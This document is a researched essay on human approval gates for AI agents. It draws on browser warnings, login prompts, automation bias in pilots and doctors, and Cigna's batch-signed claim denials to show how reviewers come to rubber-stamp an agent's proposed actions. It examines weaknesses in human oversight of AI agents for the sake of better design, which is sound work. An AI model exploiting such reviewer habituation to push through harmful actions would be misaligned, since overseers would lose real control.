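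Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that Google maintained, which was rarely wrong. Nearly everyone who clicked through was therefore heading for a dangerous site, so the adherence rate for these warnings is close to a catch rate. For malware, it was about 93% in Firefox and 77% in Chrome. These are good results, but the warnings were rare as well as accurate. Chrome installations that showed any malware warnings averaged fewer than three in about five weeks. An agent may send that many permission prompts in a minute, nearly all of them for harmless actions, so its users' catch rate could be much lower.

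The certificate figures don't give a catch rate, because many certificate warnings are false alarms and the browsers could not record which. Some of the people counted in Chrome's 70.2% were right to continue. The Firefox figure is also weaker evidence than the others, since it comes from only 10,976 warnings shown to people testing a pre-release version.

### Why the two browsers differed

Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome required one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the gap. About 84% of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox also made the third. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still clicked through more often.

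Part of the gap came from differences in what the browsers counted. Chrome gave people no way past certificate errors on some important sites, such as Google and PayPal, so its click-through rate excluded those warnings. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated its warning at every visit. Someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits a second site nine times despite its warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

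The warning's design also mattered. When Google briefly showed a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, adherence rose from about 30% to 44%. In a field experiment, design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap in adherence between the browsers.

Some of the data suggest that people were paying attention. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, and the rates would not differ like this if users dismissed every warning automatically. About a fifth of the time that Firefox users opened the window for adding an exception, they unticked the box that would have made it permanent.

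Other data suggest that people decided hastily. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common error fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, but people may also have correctly learned to expect that error on sites they know. People rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's warnings and never opening Firefox's technical details.

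Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. People who used Chrome's experimental nightly version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and the researchers assumed, but did not test, that users of these products were more skilled. Still, developers who use coding agents probably resemble these people more than they do the general public.

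### A redesign that changed behavior but barely improved understanding

Google's researchers then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) lists three things they wanted people to understand: the threat is someone on the network between the user and the site, the data at risk is the user's data on that site, and a false alarm is less likely on a well-run site such as a bank's. Failing that, they wanted people at least not to continue to the site.

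Researchers replaced the technical explanation in a Chrome warning with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. They also made the button for leaving bright blue and turned the link for continuing into gray text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design because the layout steers users toward one of the choices.

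To measure understanding, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed the text of different browsers' warnings in one plain layout. One question asked what might happen if the reader ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, malware or a hacker reading the email. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% chose the correct answer, and with the new text, 49.2% did. The new text improved on the old, but guessing would produce 50%. It did no better than the old text at conveying which data was at risk, and most people chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. Whichever browser's text they saw, people rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a movie site.

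The researchers measured adherence separately, in an experiment on users of Chrome's pre-release versions in the summer of 2014.

| Warning | Adherence rate | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New text, new layout, gray background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new layout with the gray background added 26 more. After Google released this version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain the gain. The gain may have lasted because most people saw at most one certificate warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new one.

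The people who left because of the new layout didn't necessarily know why. Felt and colleagues also could not tell whether they were leaving dangerous sites or harmless ones, and worried that some might not have found the link for continuing. This is tolerable for a browser but would be a much bigger problem for an agent. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. If a new layout raised refusals of dangerous and harmless requests alike by 27 percentage points, the reviewer would catch one or two more dangerous actions but refuse about 270 more harmless ones, and users would probably switch the prompts off.

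People understood permission screens on phones no better. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied the screens that listed an Android app's permissions before installation, using a survey of 308 people and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

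### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation can affect even people who know exactly what to refuse, so poor understanding can't explain every failure. In a series of experiments, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan, Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation to security warnings and tested whether "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance, reduce it.

Their first two experiments, published in 2016, each used a single laboratory session. One scanned people's brains and the other tracked their eyes. In both, people responded less to a warning the more often they saw it, but the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance changed. A single session can't show whether people recover after a night's rest, or whether they eventually learn to ignore changing warnings too.

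Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, therefore scanned 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings never changed, and the rest appeared in four variations, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

The tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Each time an unchanging warning reappeared during a day, people made about 0.31 fewer fixations on it, compared with 0.20 fewer for a changing one. Activity in brain areas that process images also fell with repetition. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. Varying the warning slowed the decline but did not increase the overnight recovery.

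People who look at a warning less may still obey it, since they may recognize it at a glance. To measure behavior, the researchers ran a three-week experiment on people's own Android phones, with 102 students in the final analysis. Every weekday, participants had to install and rank three apps from an unfamiliar app store, which the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the app's permissions. The researchers told participants never to install an app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. Everyone passed a quiz on these rules before starting.

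Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. After three weeks, the group whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and the group whose warnings changed refused 76%. With each additional warning, the odds of refusal fell less than half as much in the group whose warnings changed. The benefit lasted for all three weeks of the experiment, but refusals were still declining in both groups, so the results don't show how the changing warnings would perform after three months.

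This study comes close to measuring a catch rate with seeded test requests, because the researchers knew which apps were risky. The participants knew too, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the decline. Workload is also an unlikely cause, because participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. After a day or more without warnings, the odds of refusing a risky app were about 2.2 times as high, which fits habituation but might also fit ordinary tiredness.

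Another explanation is that participants learned from experience that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the group with changing warnings had the same experience and still refused more often. Their argument addresses the difference between the groups, but not the 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings, which such learning could partly explain.

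The experiment also differs from an agent's approval gate. About 37% of the warnings concerned risky apps, so participants had something to refuse nearly every day. A reviewer who sees one dangerous request in 200 gets far less practice. The researchers analyzed only the warnings for risky apps, so their results don't show whether the changing warnings also made people refuse more safe apps.

People can become habituated to repeated messages, and that habituation can spread to other kinds of message. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* summarizes two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on messages repeated in quick succession. In the first, only 14% of people immediately noticed when a message's content changed. In the second, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment,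 finds that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, and may do so even when people can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look or work differently from notifications reduced the effect. A reviewer may therefore already be habituated to an agent's first permission prompt if it looks like the messages they dismiss all day.

### Fewer warnings in the first place

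Browser makers can also remove false warnings at their source, as hospitals tried to do with alerts. According to earlier research that Akhawe and Felt cite, 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false certificate warning because their owners had set them up badly.

A browser can save the user's answer, as Firefox did. Its exception covered one certificate on one site, so a different certificate would bring the warning back. A browser can also block a threat without asking the user. When a page loaded a script from a listed malware site, Firefox blocked the script without showing a warning, while Chrome replaced the whole page with one. A third option is to check certificates in another way, for example by comparing what observers elsewhere on the internet see when they connect to the site. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this would eliminate warnings caused only by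 an untrusted issuer, but not those for a wrong name or an expired certificate.

Once false warnings are rare, a browser can reasonably add a new warning. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that people who had turned on Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing would get the change in April 2026, with Chrome 147. It also reports that 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome already used HTTPS in 2020, so most visits would not trigger the warning.

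Google also plans to limit repeat warnings. According to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025), Chrome will first try HTTPS, and will warn people only about insecure public sites that are new to them or that they rarely visit. The exemption is a compromise, because a familiar insecure site is no safer than a new one. Someone who visits one every day gets no warning on the day an intruder tampers with the connection. These reports all describe plans, and the default's general release remained unconfirmed in early October 2026.

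### Approving a sign-in

Login prompts are closer to an agent's approval gate than browser warnings are, because the person approving the request may not have made it. After someone enters a password, the service sends a message to the account owner's phone asking whether to allow the sign-in. In the simplest version, the owner taps "Approve" or "Deny".

To answer a login approval request, an account owner only needs to know whether they are signing in at that moment. Even so, Microsoft, whose Authenticator app sends these requests, reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Intruders who have stolen a password exploit this by sending requests repeatedly until the owner approves one.

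A 99% catch rate would be excellent in any of the hospital studies, but it gives less protection against an intruder, who can choose how many people to try. If an intruder has the passwords of 100 employees and sends each of them one login request, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming they decide independently. With 500 employees, the chance is over 99%.

With number matching, the account owner approves a sign-in by typing the number shown on the sign-in page into an app on their phone. When an intruder starts the sign-in, the number appears on the intruder's screen, so an owner who would otherwise approve from habit doesn't know what to type. A blind guess at a two-digit number succeeds one time in 100. Microsoft began requiring number matching for its app's approval requests in May 2023.

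Number matching does more than make approval more laborious, because it requires information that the account owner normally has only if they started the sign-in. Extra clicks had little effect in Akhawe and Felt's data, and Felt and colleagues put the gain from such hurdles at between 2% and 15%.

The case for number matching rests mainly on this mechanism. An engineer can verify that the software rejects an approval without the right number, but measuring how many break-ins number matching prevents would require comparing mistaken approvals or compromised accounts with and without it. An intruder can get around it by running a fake sign-in page that passes the number on to the owner, or by phoning the owner and reading the number out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended number matching in 2022 as an interim measure for organizations that could not yet use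 login methods that resist phishing.

Number matching would not have the same effect in an agent's permission prompt. In a login, the number separates sign-ins the person started from those somebody else started. With an agent, the person usually did start the session, and the dangerous action comes from the agent they are using, so the number would match for dangerous and harmless actions alike. Typing it might slow the person down, but it would not tell them which action to refuse.

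## Trusting the machine's answer, from flight simulators to AI-assisted diagnosis

Unlike an account owner answering a login request, a person who checks a machine's diagnosis or an agent's proposed action has to work out the right answer with the machine's answer in front of them. Psychologists began studying this situation closely in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over navigation and fault detection from pilots.

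Researchers have found that automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. At an approval gate, a reviewer who approves a harmful action because the agent recommended it makes a commission error. If the gate also labels risky requests, a reviewer who misses the danger in a request because it has no label makes an omission error.

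### A simulated cockpit with an unreliable assistant

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people make these errors when they have all the information they need to avoid them. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered the red zone. Each student had 100 such events to respond to.

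Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give bad advice, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. This table shows the average number of correct responses. For the events the aid missed, any response counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed.

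| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97% of them. (The text of the NASA report gives 65% for the first group, but the report's averages imply 59%.) Students with the aid rejected only 35% of its wrong instructions. One student rejected all six, and 23% followed all six.

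The aid still improved the overall score by five events, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. If people kept responding to it in the same way, it would improve the score as long as it was wrong less than about 20% of the time. A hospital or an airline might reasonably accept such an aid. But a safety case that relies on a person to catch the aid's mistakes has to use the 35%, not the overall score.

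The students underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, as did those who thought it made them more accurate. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the flights, so some students may have been describing how they had just behaved.

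### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, and students missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. The reminder to verify did not reliably reduce commission errors either, and pairs did no better than people working alone, although the second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve. Learning about the two errors did reduce commission errors. Students in that group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, while those who had the ordinary training followed 64%.

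*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey explain the bias mainly by attention. People with several tasks give less attention to whatever the machine usually handles well, which is often sensible. Telling them to check everything doesn't give them more attention. The review is right that training and instructions don't eliminate the bias, but Skitka's training cut commission errors by about a third.

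Three further experiments by Skitka suggest that people often fail to look at evidence that contradicts the computer. Participants read about situations involving an airplane, a car and a nuclear power plant in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and were told how reliable each was. With the two side by side, people showed no overall preference for the computer and tended to follow the more reliable source. In the simulator, by contrast, participants had to look away from the joystick task to check a gauge.

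Eye-tracking evidence from radiology supports this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly marked cases as cancer-free. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Putting the evidence beside the machine's answer should therefore help, but probably less than the written situations suggest, because real reviewers rarely know that a source is exactly 80% reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who looked at the instrument that contradicted the machine and still followed the machine.

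### Pilots and radiologists

Students in a simulator have little experience and little to lose, so it matters whether professionals do better. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots of computerized aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, the pilots missed about 55% of the failures that the automation did not announce. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire.

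Shutting down the engine may have been prudent rather than a sign of misplaced trust, because pilots can land with one engine and ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board. In Skitka's nuclear power example, people likewise tended to follow whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially when ignoring a real fault would endanger health. At an approval gate, caution usually means refusing, so it usually can't explain why a reviewer approved a harmful action.

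Pilots in the same study sometimes remembered seeing confirming evidence that had not been there. A reviewer who is asked afterwards why they approved something may therefore sincerely describe checks they never made.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw suggested categories that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The sizes of these two groups of mammograms come from the journal publisher's announcement, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

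| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures translate fairly well into the terms used for approval gates. When the suggestion was right, every incorrect rating was a needless refusal, and the rate of these was between 18% and 20%. When the suggestion was wrong, every correct rating was a catch. The catch rate may have been somewhat higher than the last column shows, because a reader could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong category. Experience more than doubled the share of wrong suggestions that readers corrected but hardly changed the needless refusal rate.

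The experiment had no group that read the scans without suggestions, so it cannot show how much of the gap between the two columns came from the help of correct suggestions and how much from the harm of wrong ones. The most experienced group also had only five people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment's figures do not carry over directly to clinics. Doctors there would have months to learn how a real product behaves. They would probably also see fewer errors than 12 in 40, and rarer errors could be harder to catch.

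Other studies found that expertise gives more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

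*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar split among doctors training in radiology. In cases of cancer, misleading AI estimates nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage trainees, while those who had completed a breast imaging rotation were about as accurate as before. These studies are also small. Together with the mammography experiment, they suggest that skill at the specific task helps people resist a wrong answer, though how much varies by study. Job titles are a poor guide to that skill, since an experienced programmer may be a beginner at judging a database command that an agent proposes.

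### Doctors advised by language models

A radiology aid usually suggests a category or marks a spot, whereas a language model can give a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

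Doctors who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 points for the diagnosis that doctors ranked first. Both differences are averages that include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three cases, doctors lost an average of about 28 points on reasoning and 37 on the leading diagnosis in those cases.

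The trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without advice. The 14-point gap therefore overstates the harm from believing the errors, because a doctor who ignored ChatGPT entirely would also have missed the good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, summarizes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with none. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to below what they achieved unaided.

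A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same format to test a remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a colored traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

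This is encouraging, but the remedy relies on the opinions of other models. It should help when they recognize the first model's error and fail when they share it. They may spot an error planted by researchers more easily than a natural mistake that they would have made themselves. A green light on such a mistake could make a doctor more confident in it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

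### When reasons help and when they persuade

Many designers expect people to judge a recommendation better if they can see the reasons for it. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this at Harvard Business School in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others also saw written reasons for the recommendation.

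Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than those who worked alone, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Adding written reasons to the recommendation increased agreement further. To check whether this agreement improved decisions, the researchers compared the decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. Evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those who worked alone, but the written reasons brought no further improvement and may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising proposals.

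Radiologists also seem prone to following incorrect AI suggestions. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* varied how much explanation accompanied correct and incorrect suggestions about mammograms. It found that the radiologists followed both kinds, and that more explanation did little to protect them from the incorrect ones.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and their experiments suggest why the results differ. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over five studies with 731 people, the researchers varied the difficulty of the maze, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money participants could earn. Explanations reduced misplaced agreement when they made checking the AI's answer much easier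 than solving the maze alone. People also checked more when accuracy paid better.

A reader can see that a highlighted path through a maze is wrong if it runs through a wall. But to check a paragraph on why a start-up's plan lacks a market, they would have to evaluate the plan themselves, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, too, users defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

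An agent's statement that it is deleting "temporary files that are no longer needed" is closer to the start-up paragraph, while a list of the files with the date each was last opened is closer to the maze. The list is useful only if the software draws it from the file system, because an agent that is mistaken about the files could also describe them wrongly.

### Deciding first, pausing and answering for the result

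A reviewer can also commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this with making people wait for the AI's recommendation and with showing it only on request. These designs reduced agreement with wrong recommendations more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less and gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

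Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried the first approach with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. Deciding first may therefore make people stick to their own answer without making them better at judging the machine's. This suits a reviewer who is usually right, but an inexperienced reader with a good AI system would reject more of its correct suggestions.

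The approach also uses up most of the time the machine was meant to save, since the person has to do the task. It is hard to apply to an agent's actions, because a reviewer often can't know in advance which command the agent should run. The reviewer could instead write down what the task should and shouldn't touch before the agent starts, such as "only files in this folder, and no email". This takes a minute, and the reviewer can then compare each request with something the agent didn't write.

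Forced pauses are easier to build, but a 30-second pause on each of 1,000 requests adds more than eight hours. Nearly all of that time would go to harmless requests, and the reviewer may spend it looking at something else. A pause makes more sense for rare requests with serious consequences, particularly if the reviewer has something to check on the screen in the meantime.

Making people accountable has had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling responsible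 may make people check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible.

Telling reviewers that they are responsible may not change how responsible they feel. What they are accountable for also matters. A reviewer whose manager counts completed requests per hour is accountable for speed. One who is punished for every missed danger but never for a needless refusal has good reason to refuse anything unfamiliar.

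### Why fewer prompts won't remove it

Fatigue can't explain most of these results. The doctors in the 2025 trial had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each, but they still did worse when the advice was wrong. In Skitka's study, students without the aid flew for as long as those with it and noticed nearly all of the same six events.

Workload does matter, because people check automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Repetition may matter too. The mammography readers got faster during the session, which could reflect practice, haste or growing trust. Sending a reviewer fewer requests would give them more time for each one, but it wouldn't give them more reason to doubt the agent.

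A more reliable agent could make the problem worse. In earlier experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey review, people handling several tasks caught far fewer failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If an operator measures reviewers' catch rate while an agent is new and erratic, that rate may not hold once the agent has behaved well for six months.

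Operators can measure automation bias separately from poor understanding using the comparison from the 1999 experiment. They could show some reviewers a harmful command as an agent's recommendation, show others the same command with no recommendation, and ask both groups whether it should run. If the second group refuses it much more often, reviewers understand the command well enough but are deferring to the agent. If both groups approve it, they probably don't understand what it does, and a warning about overtrusting the agent won't help.

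## Insurance denials signed in seconds, and what the law asks of a human decision

The people in those experiments looked at each case before they accepted the machine's answer. At Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, doctors signed denials prepared by software and appear to have spent about a second on each, according to internal records. Patients sued, and a federal court has given a preliminary view on whether such a quick signature counts as a human decision.

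### How Cigna's software prepared denials

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on company documents and interviews with former officials. Cigna had a list of the diagnoses for which it accepted certain tests and procedures. Software called PxDx compared every claim for those services with the list. If the diagnosis didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

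According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents.

PxDx resembles an agent's approval gate more closely than hospital alerts do, because the proposal comes from the machine. The dangerous requests are denials of claims that Cigna should have paid. Nobody has published the catch rate, which is the share of those denials that the doctors refuse to sign.

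The system's savings per denial left little money for real review. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built it, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim could cost more than paying it. An ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and reviewed by a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system. It had been paying for the test without question, and officials estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each of those denials had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money on them.

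Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was meant to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody lost care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims* said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" a simple tool. The company also disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them, but it declined to answer ProPublica's further questions.

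### Review time as evidence

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, but the number of denials alone limits how long its doctors could have spent on each one. ProPublica saw monthly scorecards that listed each medical director's PxDx cases, and former Cigna doctors said the figures were total denials. The first two months of 2022 had about 40 working days, or 320 hours at eight hours a day. The last column of this table divides those hours by each doctor's denials, assuming the doctor did nothing else.

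| Medical director | Denials in two months | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Longest possible average per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 121,000 | 40 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| B | more than 80,000 | 27 hours | 14.4 seconds |
| C | more than 63,000 | 21 hours | 18.3 seconds |

If the total of 300,000 covers the same two months, these three people signed most of the denials. Their limits don't depend on how Cigna measured time, so they would hold even if the 1.2 seconds were inaccurate.

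Whether nine seconds is enough depends on what the doctor has to do. One way to estimate the minimum time for a real review is to count the words the doctor has to read. Adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute, or four a second, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. Cigna said in a court filing that its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. If the procedure and diagnosis take up ten words and the relevant part of the policy forty, reading them takes about 12 seconds, not counting time to think. A doctor who knows the policy by heart still needs two or three seconds to read the other ten words, and could read only about five in 1.2 seconds.

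An experienced reviewer may recognize a familiar pair of codes faster than they could read them. Any minimum review time should therefore be short enough that few people would defend a decision made faster.

The minimum review time also depends on which mistakes the review is supposed to catch. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through his employer, had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Medical director A denied the claim. The test had confirmed the deficiency, but another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of one, though he was unlikely to have such a record without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Nobody could have found that mistake by looking at two codes. A few seconds may be enough to check codes, but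 a minimum for judging whether a patient needed a test has to allow minutes to read the file.

Batch signing makes the average time per claim hard to interpret. A doctor with 1,000 denials might open ten files for two minutes each and sign the other 990 in batches of 50, at ten seconds a batch. Her average would be 1.4 seconds, although she reviewed ten claims properly and spent only a fifth of a second on each of the others. Another doctor who opens a batch of 50, goes to lunch for 50 minutes and then signs without reading anything would average a minute per claim.

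Even so, an average limits how many claims could have had a real review. If the average is *m* seconds, the share of claims that received at least *T* seconds can't exceed *m* / *T*, because a larger share would take more than the total time spent. With an average of 1.2 seconds, at most 12% of the claims got ten seconds and at most 1%, or 3,000 of 300,000, got two minutes. Going by the scorecard alone, at most 8% of medical director A's denials could have had two minutes.

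Signing in batches can be reasonable. If fifty claims pair the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor could think hard about that pairing once and apply the answer to all fifty. But the doctor has then made one decision about a rule, and a log that records fifty decisions about patients is misleading. The doctor also never sees the patient who is an exception. The same applies when someone approves an agent's whole plan, or tells it to stop asking about a type of command.

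An operator who wants to use review time as evidence should therefore report the share of decisions made below the floor, and count requests approved together as one decision. Requiring reviewers to meet the floor would spoil the measure, because they would learn to wait before clicking.

### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge generally assumes that the patients' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

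The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had done so, because the patients themselves said doctors were using the software. Drozd disagreed, holding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. The patients could therefore proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

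Drozd also considered a California law under which only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may deny care as medically unnecessary. He found that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm was denying the claims, and doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each couldn't even oversee it. The order set no minimum review time, so it doesn't settle whether ten seconds would have been enough.

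The patients lost on other points. Drozd dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that it hadn't processed their claims, and they offered no evidence that it had.

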